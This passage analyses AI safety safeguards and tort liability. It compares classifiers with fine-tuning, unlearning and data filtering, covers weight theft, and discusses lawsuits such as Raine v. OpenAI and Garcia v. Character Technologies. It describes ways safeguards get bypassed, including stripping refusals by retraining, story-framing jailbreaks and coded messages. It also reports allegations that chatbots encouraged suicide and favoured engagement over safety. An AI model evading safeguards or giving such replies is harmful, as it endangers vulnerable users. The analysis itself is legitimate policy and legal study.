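Someone else who runs a copy of the weights decides which safeguards to use with it. Suppose a former employee copies Studybell's weights and loads them on a rented server. Messages to that copy bypass Studybell's account check, classifiers and system prompt, and the company keeps no log of the replies. The filter of 20 March still protects pupils who use the official app, but it does nothing for anyone using the copy.

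The same is true when a company publishes its weights deliberately. It can supply a classifier and require its use in the licence, but a user who wants harmful output won't run it. Honest companies that build on the weights have to add their own safeguards, and some will do it badly. As AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) points out, the original developer also has less ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards once copies have spread. If the developer later discovers a fault, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it.

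Changes to a model's weights carry over when the model is copied, but some last longer than others. Anyone with modest skills can often remove safety fine-tuning or unlearning with a few hundred training steps, while filtering the training data from the start gives longer protection. Built-in refusals may also be weak from the beginning. According to NIST, the US standards agency, British and American government testers found that the safeguards in Moonshot's earlier K3 model did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking.

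Theft of model weights matters most for companies that separate a public model from a restricted one with filters alone. A thief who copied the weights of Anthropic's Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5, since the weights are the same. The stolen model would keep its trained refusals until the thief removed them. A provider that relies on external safeguards therefore needs to secure its weights well, and an expert assessing the safeguards should assess that security too.

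### How the two kinds of fix compare

The table compares external safeguards with changes to the weights. The speeds are rough estimates, as before.

| | External safeguards | Weight-level changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate | 0.5% in Anthropic's 2025 red-team sample, with both classifiers and safety training | About 14% in the same sample with safety training alone; no comparable figure for unlearning or data filtering |
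| False positives | Easy to count; Anthropic's cheapest 2026 design refused 0.05% of real traffic, though stricter filters block far more | Harder to count; they appear as needless refusals or poorer answers on related subjects |
| Speed | Minutes for a prompt, days or weeks for a classifier | About a day for a rollback, weeks for fine-tuning or unlearning, months for a new model |
| Reversibility | The provider can switch them off at once | Easy on the provider's own servers if it kept the old weights |
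| Auditability | An inspector can read the rules and logs, and test the product with the safeguard on and off | An inspector can compare behaviour before and after but can't confirm from the weights that the knowledge has gone |
| Survival if others get the weights | None | Fine-tuning and unlearning often fail within a few hundred training steps; data filtering resisted 10,000; a rollback doesn't affect existing copies |

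The bypass rates are the least reliable part of the comparison, because the red-teamers wrote their prompts to defeat classifiers. Studies of unlearning and data filtering mostly report quiz scores, which can't be converted into the share of harmful requests that succeed in conversation. *Deep Ignorance* compares weight-level changes only with one another. No published test appears to have had the same attackers seek the same harmful output from a model behind a filter and from a version of that model retrained to avoid the harm, with false positives counted for both.

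In OpenAI's contest with GPT-5-Mini, retraining cut the success rate of attacks, and having a second model check the replies cut it further. That suggests the two fixes work well together. But OpenAI did not report the second model's effect without retraining, so we can't tell from the contest which fix would do more alone.

### When each kind of fix is better

The best argument for changing the weights is that a filter works only where it is connected and only on what it can recognise. If Studybell launches a voice version and an engineer forgets to connect the classifier, the original danger returns in full. The same happens if a software error switches the filter off, or if a pupil uses a code that the main model can decode and the classifier can't. A model that has learned to respond well to distress does so wherever it is used. If it also lacks the dangerous knowledge, an attacker who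 gets past its refusals can extract less.

Filters have the advantage that a developer can aim them at a specific problem and measure how well they work. Studybell can block self-harm advice for pupils while letting school counsellors discuss it, and it can test the filter without having to check whether the chatbot has become worse at unrelated tasks such as French. A change to the weights affects every user and may alter behaviour that nobody thought to test. It can also give false confidence, since a model may pass an unlearning test and still have the knowledge. Some capabilities are also worth keeping, because a programmer who wants to repair a security flaw needs a model that can recognise one.

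Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on the danger and on who holds the weights. If a company plans to publish the weights of a model that can explain how to make a biological weapon, a filter offers almost no protection, and filtering the training data is the best-supported option. For a hosted chatbot that sometimes responds badly to a distressed child, a filter can prevent most of the harm within weeks, and fine-tuning can then improve the replies that the filter would otherwise have to catch.

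Studybell could therefore add its classifier on 20 March and spend the spring fine-tuning the model. To measure the training's effect, its engineers could switch the classifier off in a test environment and send the old and new models the same thousand messages from distressed teenagers. If the old model gave 60 harmful replies and the new one gave 50, the company would still depend almost entirely on its filter.

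## Duty of care: when stopping at a filter is reasonable

If fine-tuning barely improves Studybell's model, the company has to decide whether to keep working on the weights or rely on its filter. In an American negligence case, a jury would decide whether that choice was reasonable. The best-known attempt to define reasonableness precisely comes from United States v. Carroll Towing, a case about a barge.

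### The Carroll Towing formula

In January 1944, a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of some barges in New York Harbor. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted away, struck a tanker and sank with her cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak and call for help. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the court had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. Judge Learned Hand wrote that this depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the loss *L* if she did, and the burden *B* of taking adequate precautions. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

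*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, because the harbour was crowded and wartime crews were working in a hurry.

When a company already has some safeguards, the right side of the formula has to be the loss that one more precaution would prevent. Suppose a product causes an expected loss of $10 million a year and a filter prevents $9 million of it. The next precaution can then prevent at most $1 million a year, however dangerous the product was before the filter.

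Juries seldom see the formula. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, lists likelihood, severity and burden as factors to weigh but does not require multiplying them. The arithmetic is still useful to expert witnesses and to a company deciding what to do next.

### Ten thousand attempts a year

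Suppose people make 10,000 harmful attempts a year on a chatbot whose safety training lets 14% succeed. Filters costing $5 million a year would reduce the success rate to 0.5%. Retraining the model would cost another $10 million a year and halve the number of remaining successful attempts. Assume for now that every successful attempt causes one injury.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Injuries a year | Loss averted at $50,000 per injury | Loss averted at $50 million per injury |
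|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | $5 million | from 1,400 to 50 | $67.5 million | $67.5 billion |
| Retraining, once the filters are in place | $10 million | from 50 to 25 | $1.25 million | $1.25 billion |

If each injury costs $50,000, leaving out the filters is plainly negligent, but the company can use filters without retraining, because retraining would cost $10 million and prevent 25 injuries worth an eighth of that. If each injury costs $50 million, as might happen in an attack on a hospital's computers, the company has to retrain as well. The threshold is $400,000 per injury, where preventing 25 injuries is worth the $10 million that retraining costs.

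Together, the two precautions would have prevented $68.75 million in losses for $15 million, as a claimant's lawyer might argue, but nearly all of that benefit comes from the filters. Without filters, retraining that halved the original 1,400 injuries would save $35 million and easily justify its cost. A good filter can therefore make it reasonable to skip retraining that would otherwise be needed.

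The 14% and 0.5% figures come from Anthropic's 2025 red-team sample, so they don't describe ordinary users or any other company's product. The set-up that achieved 0.5% also refused too many ordinary requests to be practical, and the burden *B* includes that inconvenience as well as the cost of computing. Suppose a stricter threshold would prevent ten more injuries worth $50,000 each but wrongly block two million more harmless requests. It is worth adopting only if each wrongly blocked request costs the user less than 25 cents on average.

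The assumption that every successful bypass causes an injury matters even more. If only one in a hundred does, the filters prevent 13.5 injuries instead of 1,350. At $50,000 per injury, that avoids $675,000 in harm, which is too little to make even the filters mandatory under the formula. An expert who multiplies a bypass rate by the cost of an injury, without evidence of how often forbidden output leads to one, can be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

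Fine-tuning would cost Studybell much less, say $1 million a year. Suppose its filter misses 20 dangerous messages a day, or 7,300 a year, and one harmful reply in a hundred contributes to an injury valued at $1 million. If fine-tuning worked as well as it did for GPT-5-Mini, harmful replies to those messages would fall from 6.6% to 0.7%, preventing about $4.3 million in injuries a year. If it only cut them from 6% to 5%, it would prevent about $730,000. Under the formula, Studybell must fine-tune in the first case but not in the second. It can't know in advance which case applies, but a small trial would cost far less than the full programme, and a company that never ran one would struggle to defend its decision to stop at the filter.

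Retraining is also only one possible next step. Human review of the highest-scoring conversations might cost $200,000 and prevent ten of the 50 injuries left in the first example, avoiding $500,000 in harm. Showing that retraining was too expensive would not excuse the company for skipping that review.

### Industry custom and its limit

Companies accused of negligence often argue that they followed industry practice. Hand rejected that argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges off New Jersey in March 1928 when a gale sank two of them. With working radio receivers, the tugs' crews could have heard the storm warnings and taken shelter. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, but Hand held the tugs' owners liable. He wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care, but a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available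 devices". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) attributes the result to the low cost of a radio compared with the value of the lost cargo.

In 2026, leading AI companies usually train their models to refuse requests on the most dangerous subjects and also add classifiers. A firm that took an open model with weak refusals and put a list of banned words in front of it would fall below that practice, and a jury could count that against it. A firm that matched the practice would have a decent but incomplete defence. The British government's tests showed that safeguards on other subjects are much weaker. If better protection for teenagers in distress is cheap, a provider can't excuse its weak filter by pointing to equally weak ones elsewhere.

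Many developers now publish safety frameworks, which list the dangers they test for and the safeguards they will apply. Kierans and colleagues argue that such voluntary standards already have potential legal force in the United States, because courts measure care by reasonable practice as well as common practice. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the standards agency NIST. California's Senate Bill 53 strengthens the point by requiring large developers to publish how they build national, international and industry best practices into their frameworks, according to Winston & Strawn's *Winston’s AI Monthly Recap* (2025).

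A framework can help a claimant by showing that the company knew about a danger and considered a particular precaution workable. If Studybell had promised to test every update with messages from distressed teenagers and then skipped the test in February, the parents' lawyer would hardly need an expert to explain what a careful company does. But a company's breach of its own rule is only evidence of negligence, not conclusive proof, because otherwise companies would be safest promising very little.

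### What a known failure rate proves

A claimant has to show that a reasonable company would have foreseen harm of the same general kind. The company need not have foreseen the particular victim or the exact wording of the attack. If it knows that 0.5% of attempts succeed and there are 10,000 attempts a year, it can expect about 50 successes a year, even though it can't predict who will make them.

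The same figure can support the defence on the separate question of whether the company took enough care. It shows that the company tested its filter, and it lets an expert compare the remaining risk with the cost of reducing it. Avoiding such evidence by not testing is a poor strategy, because negligence also covers dangers that the company should have known about, and a company with no test results can't show that the remaining risk was small.

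A filter's known failure rate also becomes outdated. If a working jailbreak spreads online in June, a provider that hears about it can no longer rely on its April figure. Preventing the next injury may then require only retraining the classifier on new examples, which takes days. In their comparison with cybersecurity, Kierans and colleagues describe a similar standard, under which developers keep monitoring the product and have a duty to patch the flaws they learn about.

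### When the user defeats the safeguard

A provider may still argue that the user caused the harm by deliberately getting round the filter. This argument treats the user's act as a superseding cause, which is an intervening act so unexpected that the earlier carelessness no longer counts as a legal cause of the injury. American courts generally reject the argument when the intervening act is the same danger that made the precaution necessary. For example, a burglary is a foreseeable result of a landlord leaving the front door lock broken. Companies build classifiers and pay red-teamers because they expect jailbreaks, so they will find it hard to argue that one was unexpected.

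If a team of experts needed three days to get past a filter, the provider may have taken reasonable care, because preventing that attack might have cost far more than it was worth. The user's own fault can also reduce the damages. Under California's rule of comparative fault, an adult who spends a night defeating a safeguard and is then hurt by the result might recover little. That reduction doesn't apply to a bystander whom the same adult injures, since the bystander did nothing wrong. Juries judge a child's fault by what a reasonably careful child of the same age would do.

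A company can still be liable when the user is also held responsible. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if they failed to provide adequate security, and suggest the same principle for AI. Criminal law could develop similarly. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers AI agents that hire people to carry out parts of a crime. It proposes offences for users who knowingly bypass guardrails and separate liability for developers over public harm. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties have pressed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them.

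OpenAI is raising a related defence in a Florida lawsuit brought by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield the company's conduct.

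Whether OpenAI could have known enough to act depends on the precaution in question. Knowing that some users will ask for advice on planning a shooting is enough to justify a filter against it, but a duty to call the police about one user would normally require some reason to suspect that user in particular. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had already banned the future killer, so it had at least some information about her. According to Edelson (2026), a law firm that represents claimants, the complaints also allege that OpenAI did nothing when she continued the conversations on a second account. OpenAI says it found that account only after the attack, so the dispute will partly concern what its systems had detected before then.

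### Raine v. OpenAI

Most of these questions arise in the case of Adam Raine, a California high school student. According to the complaint, as reported in ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*, he started using ChatGPT for help with schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was telling it about his anxiety. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. That August, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Edelson, the law firm representing them, calls it the first wrongful death suit against the company.

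The parents allege that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, drew him away from his family and gave him specific information about suicide methods. They also allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o out in 2024 to compete with Google, and that Altman's decision to move the launch forward "made proper safety testing impossible" (complaint quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). In an amended complaint, they also allege that OpenAI replaced clear limits on conversations about self-harm with contradictory instructions to keep such conversations going without encouraging self-harm.

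The allegation most relevant to external safeguards is that OpenAI's own classifier flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%, according to Tech Policy Press's account of the complaint. The *First Amended Complaint* describes his decline as a pattern that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped". His parents say that nothing ended the conversations, and Fortune (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI put continued engagement ahead of his safety.

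No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. If they are, the classifier detected the danger, but the surrounding software failed to respond properly to its scores. The parents would then not need to show that OpenAI should have retrained the model, because less burdensome external safeguards were available. The complaint proposes several, including age verification, parental controls and automatically ending conversations about suicide methods.

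OpenAI could answer that acting on the flags was harder than it sounds. If a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users produced a million high-scoring conversations a week, and each took five minutes to review, the company would need about 2,100 full-time reviewers. Ending the conversations automatically would cost very little, but it could leave a suicidal person feeling abandoned. A compromise, such as connecting the user to a crisis service after several high scores, would avoid some of both problems. A jury would want to know whether OpenAI had considered this before April 2025 and what it would have cost.

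On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a post about how ChatGPT handles people in distress, acknowledging that its safeguards can be less reliable in long exchanges than in short ones because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. It also admitted gaps in which "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. These statements are good evidence that the weaknesses exist, but to prove negligence the family has to show what OpenAI knew, or should have known, while Adam was using the product. The company wrote that it had "learned over time" about the problem with long conversations, so his parents' lawyers will want its earlier test results.

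In its formal answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the full chat history shows that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts and other risk factors that predated his use of it by several years. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) also reports OpenAI's claim that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

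The referrals could help the company by showing that a safeguard worked at least some of the time. They could also help the family, who can ask why, if ChatGPT detected the danger more than 100 times, the company kept relying on a response that evidently wasn't enough. Adam's earlier difficulties don't settle causation either, because California law requires only that a defendant's carelessness be a substantial factor in the harm, and there can be several.

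OpenAI also blames misuse. Its terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and in its filing it calls Adam's use unforeseeable and improper, according to PC Gamer. The claim that his use was unforeseeable seems weak, because a company that forbids a particular use has already thought of it. Adam got past some safeguards by saying his questions were for a story, but his family alleges in the complaint that ChatGPT suggested this. If the family proves that, OpenAI can hardly call the evasion the user's independent act.

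OpenAI has stronger arguments in older California cases on suicide. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeal court said that suicide generally breaks the chain of causation from another's negligence if the person who died understood the act and could have controlled the impulse. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not licensed therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to professionals. The Raines can answer that a company designing a product for millions of people, including teenagers, is in a different position from a pastor, and that their complaint concerns harmful replies as well as a failure to help. No appeal court appears to have decided how these precedents apply to chatbots.

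The case was still at an early stage in late 2026. On 3 February, a judge ordered it coordinated with other ChatGPT suits, over the Raines' opposition, and paused the cases until a trial judge took charge (California Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The San Francisco proceeding, JCCP 5431, began with 12 cases. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes the lawyers' summary of eight of them. Of those eight, five concern deaths and four include claims of negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law can itself establish a lack of care, without any argument about *B*, *P* and *L*.

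Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents claimants, reports that more suits followed in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix report that the group expects its new cases to join the San Francisco proceeding. Raine appears to have no trial date and no ruling on whether OpenAI was negligent.

### Proposed standards of care for developers

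With few rulings to guide them, scholars have suggested what a careful developer should have to do. Kierans and colleagues would judge a company largely by its records. They want the next version of NIST's framework to require developers to document how they weighed risks against other goals, and to guard against "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts, a phrase from research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. They also support outside checks like those aviation regulators require for aircraft software. Under such a standard, a provider could stop at a filter if it had measured the remaining risk, considered retraining and written down a sensible reason for not doing it.

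They also argue that developers of the most capable models should owe a wider duty of care, because some of the danger, such as theft of the weights, arises before anyone uses the product. These developers would also have to show that they had secured the weights and considered which capabilities to train. The wider duty makes sense for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but it would add less in Studybell's case, where nearly all the danger comes from replies to pupils.

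In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts draw evidence from an AI system's observable behaviour. Its goals would be evidence of intent, its predictions of foresight, and its safety architecture of the standard of care. The system itself would have no legal responsibility, but the evidence would help a court divide blame among the people and companies that developed, fine-tuned, deployed and used the system. In a case like Raine, a high classifier score would be evidence of foresight, and the software's response to that score would be evidence about care.

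Treating a product's safety architecture as evidence of care suits external safeguards, since thresholds and logs are easier to inspect than model weights. But it could also mislead a court, because a company might have five layers of filtering that all miss the same kind of message, while a competitor with one well-tested layer protects users better. The court should therefore also ask for failure rates.

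### Can a jury price the risk?

All these approaches require someone to decide when more safety is worth the burden, and critics doubt that juries can do it. Jurors learn about the case after somebody has been hurt, when the danger looks more obvious. They hear from one grieving family but not from the thousands of users whom a stricter filter would have inconvenienced. Hand conceded in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that only the burden of care can ever be estimated in numbers, and that even this is often impossible.

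Juries may also punish a company for weighing the cost of a safety improvement against the harm it would prevent. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a case about the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, jurors saw evidence that Ford had done this. They awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. An AI provider that writes "retraining would prevent 25 injuries but isn't worth $10 million" might reasonably fear the same reaction.

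For injuries like the girl's, the objection would apply equally to cases about cars, drugs and hospitals, where juries already put a value on deaths and injuries. Juries have begun to do the same for online services. In a California case against Meta, *Minute Order* (2026) records Judge Carolyn Kuhl's refusal to end a claim by a plaintiff known as K.G.M. before trial. Kuhl had ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but had let negligence claims go ahead. In March 2026, verdicts in California and New Mexico found social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Those verdicts show that courts are willing to let juries weigh the risks of online services, though they don't prove that the juries weighed them correctly.

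The objection is much stronger for rare disasters. Imagine that retraining a model for $10 million a year would remove the risk that someone uses it to cause an epidemic costing $100 billion. An expert who puts that risk at one in a thousand a year would value retraining at $100 million a year, while one who puts it at one in ten million would value it at $10,000. With no past cases to compare, a jury has little basis for choosing between them. A lawsuit afterwards can't make up for such a loss either, since the damages would exceed what almost any company could pay.

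Kierans and colleagues suggest borrowing from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped nuclear operators' liability at the insurance available to the industry. A federal body would certify AI developers that followed demanding safety practices, and a cap on liability would encourage developers to take part. The cap would make their costs more predictable, but it would not change the danger and could leave victims with unpaid losses. Any safety benefit would therefore depend on the practices the scheme required. For catastrophic risks, having specialists set those requirements in advance still makes more sense than asking jurors to estimate the odds of an epidemic.

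## Design defect: is a product with a filter still defective?

In a design-defect claim, the court examines the chatbot the girl used, and Studybell can lose even if its staff were careful. American courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is too dangerous, and a chatbot with a filter may pass one but not the other.

### The two American tests

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits, usually by comparing the design with a safer alternative.

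Many states follow the version of the risk-utility test in section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was "not reasonably safe" without it. The weighing resembles the Carroll Towing formula but applies to the design instead of the company's conduct. According to the official comments, an alternative that would have saved the claimant isn't enough if it would have created equal or greater dangers for others. A filter that ended every conversation about suicide might fail for that reason, because some pupils would lose a chance to get help. The girl's parents would do better to propose a filter that replaces the harmful reply with a crisis line number.

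California gives claimants a choice of two tests. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), falling lumber hit a man after he scrambled out of a loader that had begun to tip on sloping ground. The California Supreme Court ruled that a claimant can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In weighing these, the jury considers how serious and likely the danger was, and whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had.

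The burden of proof matters a great deal here because there appears to be no fair published comparison between a filter and retraining. In a state that follows section 2(b), the lack of evidence would hurt the parents if they proposed retraining as the safer design. In California it would hurt Studybell, which would have to prove that its design was good enough without retraining.

Under the consumer expectations test, a filter that let the harmful reply through does little to help Studybell's defense. Jurors know without expert testimony that a homework chatbot for children shouldn't give self-harm advice. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited this test to cases in which people know from everyday experience how safe the design should be. Most people don't know how well a chatbot should handle a user who gets past its filter by writing in code, so in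 that case the jury would have to weigh the design's risks and benefits instead.

A provider's marketing can raise customers' expectations of safety. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states suing OpenAI mainly accuse it of making unfounded safety claims. The states also cite OpenAI's age ratings of 12 and 13 for its app, and point out that some guardrails are easy to get round. An injured user could use the same safety claims to show what an ordinary customer expected. A company that had published its filter's failure rate might answer that customers knew the filter would sometimes fail, though few parents read technical reports.

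### Is the product the service or the model?

A filter helps the provider most if the court treats the whole service as the product. The court then asks how often the app gives harmful advice, and a good enough filter can make the product safe even though the model could still write such advice. If the court treats the model as the product, the filter is only a guard added to something dangerous, and Studybell has to explain why it didn't make the model safer.

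For a hosted chatbot, it makes more sense to treat the service as the product, because users can reach the model only through the service. The parents can still propose the same service with a retrained model as an alternative design if they have evidence that it would have been safer.

When a company publishes its model's weights, the model is the product people receive, and a filter on the company's website can hardly make a downloaded copy safe. Renting out a model falls between publishing its weights and running it on the company's own website. Under section 5 of the Restatement, the supplier of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and the combination made that product defective.

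Some suppliers offer safety filters as an option. New York's highest court considered a similar arrangement in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A school bus company had declined to buy reversing alarms, and one of its buses backed into a driver. The court held that a manufacturer is not liable for leaving out optional safety equipment if three conditions hold:

- The buyer knows the product well and knows that the equipment is available.
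- The product is reasonably safe without the equipment in some normal uses.
- The buyer is in a position to weigh the risk of going without it.

A hospital with its own software engineers might meet those conditions when it rents a model, but a small firm building a chatbot for children may not, because it may not know how often the unfiltered model gives dangerous replies.

### A machine guard or a warning?

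A manufacturer usually can't avoid liability by warning about a danger that it could reasonably have removed. The Restatement's comments require the safer design where a warning would leave a significant part of the risk, because people overlook or forget warnings. A comment in the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) was more favorable to manufacturers, treating a product as free of defects if it was safe for anyone who followed an adequate warning.

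A classifier that blocks a harmful reply is closer to a machine guard than to a warning, because it protects the girl even if she reads nothing or isn't thinking clearly. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes and a clause in the terms of use that forbids questions about self-harm are both warnings. If Studybell shows a crisis line number next to the harmful advice, that is in substance a warning too, because the advice is still on the screen. A provider might call any of these a "safety layer", so the court should ask whether the dangerous text still reaches the user.

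A filter is less reliable than most machine guards. If a classifier misses 2% of undisguised harmful requests, it is like a guard that leaves the blade uncovered one time in fifty. A jury can value this partial protection by the number of harmful replies it prevents.

Users can also bypass a filter, much as workers remove guards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics machine, and New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a worker's injury. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a forklift's overhead guard was removable by design, and the same court let the injured worker's claim go ahead. Someone who retrains a downloaded model to strip out its refusals resembles the employer who cut the hole. A chatbot that gives forbidden answers to anyone who says they are writing a story is more like the forklift, because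 its maker supplied a safeguard that is easy to bypass.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the leading American ruling on chatbots and design defects. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. When ruling, the judge had to accept her account of the facts as true, and no jury ever tested it.

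According to the complaint, Sewell started using Character A.I. in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages twelve and up. He talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, sometimes in sexual terms, and also with one described as a licensed therapist. He became withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. His parents, who did not know what the app was like, took him to a therapist and later took away his phone. He found it on 28 February 2024 and told a character that he could come home to her right away. The character encouraged him to, and he died that day.

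Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked at Google before starting the company and later returned there. She claimed strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She also claimed negligence per se, based on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the app was a service and that the First Amendment protected its output.

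On 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let nearly all the claims proceed. She accepted that courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. For example, an appeals court had rejected strict liability over video games and films that allegedly led a boy to kill. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product when the victim of a road accident blamed its design for distracting the driver. Conway likewise treated Character A.I. as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

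Conway's examples of alleged design faults were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave users no way to exclude indecent content and had characters with human mannerisms. The first three concern external safeguards the app lacked. On her reasoning, a claimant therefore has a stronger case if they complain that the provider left out an age check or a filter than if they complain about what the chatbot said.

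A defendant could object that claimants can easily evade this line by recasting almost any complaint about content as a complaint that the company failed to filter it. Conway answered that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That answer works well for an age check, which operates the same way whatever the chatbot says, but it is less convincing for a filter on one subject, because the filter has to classify text by its meaning.

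Garcia's experts would also have had to show that a safer design, such as an age check or a classifier that scored the whole conversation, would have changed what happened. A classifier that scored each reply separately would probably have let the character's last reply through, because nothing in that reply alone refers to self-harm.

Conway kept Google in the case partly as an alleged component manufacturer. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and had supplied computing services that the app could not have existed without. Character Technologies' use of methods that Google had published would not have been enough. A company that supplies a model or a classifier therefore takes on more legal risk the more closely it works on a customer's product.

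Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a case summary from the free-speech organisation FIRE, criticises her analysis as cursory. Conway also found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk they could control. Of the claims against the remaining defendants, she dismissed only the one for emotional distress.

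In July 2025 the court refused to certify the ruling for an immediate appeal (McWaters and Stubblefield, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, 2026). The parties settled the following January. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case.

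Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether a safer design would have saved Sewell, and no appeals court considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, the ruling did not address Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content that other people provide.

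Commentators disagree about whether the court decided that the app was a product. McWaters and Stubblefield write that it did, while Mondaq describes the question as still open when the claims went ahead. Conway decided only that the complaint described a product, not that the evidence proved it, and other judges are free to disagree with her. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early wins like this one may give claimants false hope.

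### Chatbot rulings since Garcia

By early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot's design was defective. Most of the rulings concern how and where the cases will proceed. In April, for example, a federal judge in San Francisco refused to pause or dismiss a suit brought for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother. The suit alleges that ChatGPT's design fed his delusions. According to Courthouse News, OpenAI had argued that the case was too similar to one in state court, but the judge doubted that the state case would resolve everything.

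The coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco are likely to produce a more important ruling. The claimants allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous because it reinforces delusions and endorses suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved their lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). As of 1 December, the families still did not know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026).

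If OpenAI argues there that ChatGPT is a service, it can cite Judge Carolyn Kuhl's decision in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023) that social media platforms are not products. Her ruling does not bind Schulman, and ChatGPT differs from a platform that mainly passes on what other people write. The ruling may also matter less than it seems, because the negligence claims continued and led to the March 2026 California verdict against the companies behind Instagram and YouTube. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* puts the award at $6 million, half of it punitive.

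OpenAI has made the product argument most bluntly in three suits over the Florida State University shooting. According to Law360, the company argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. A decision from the federal court hearing those suits would most directly test Conway's reasoning, since that court and Conway's are both in Florida.

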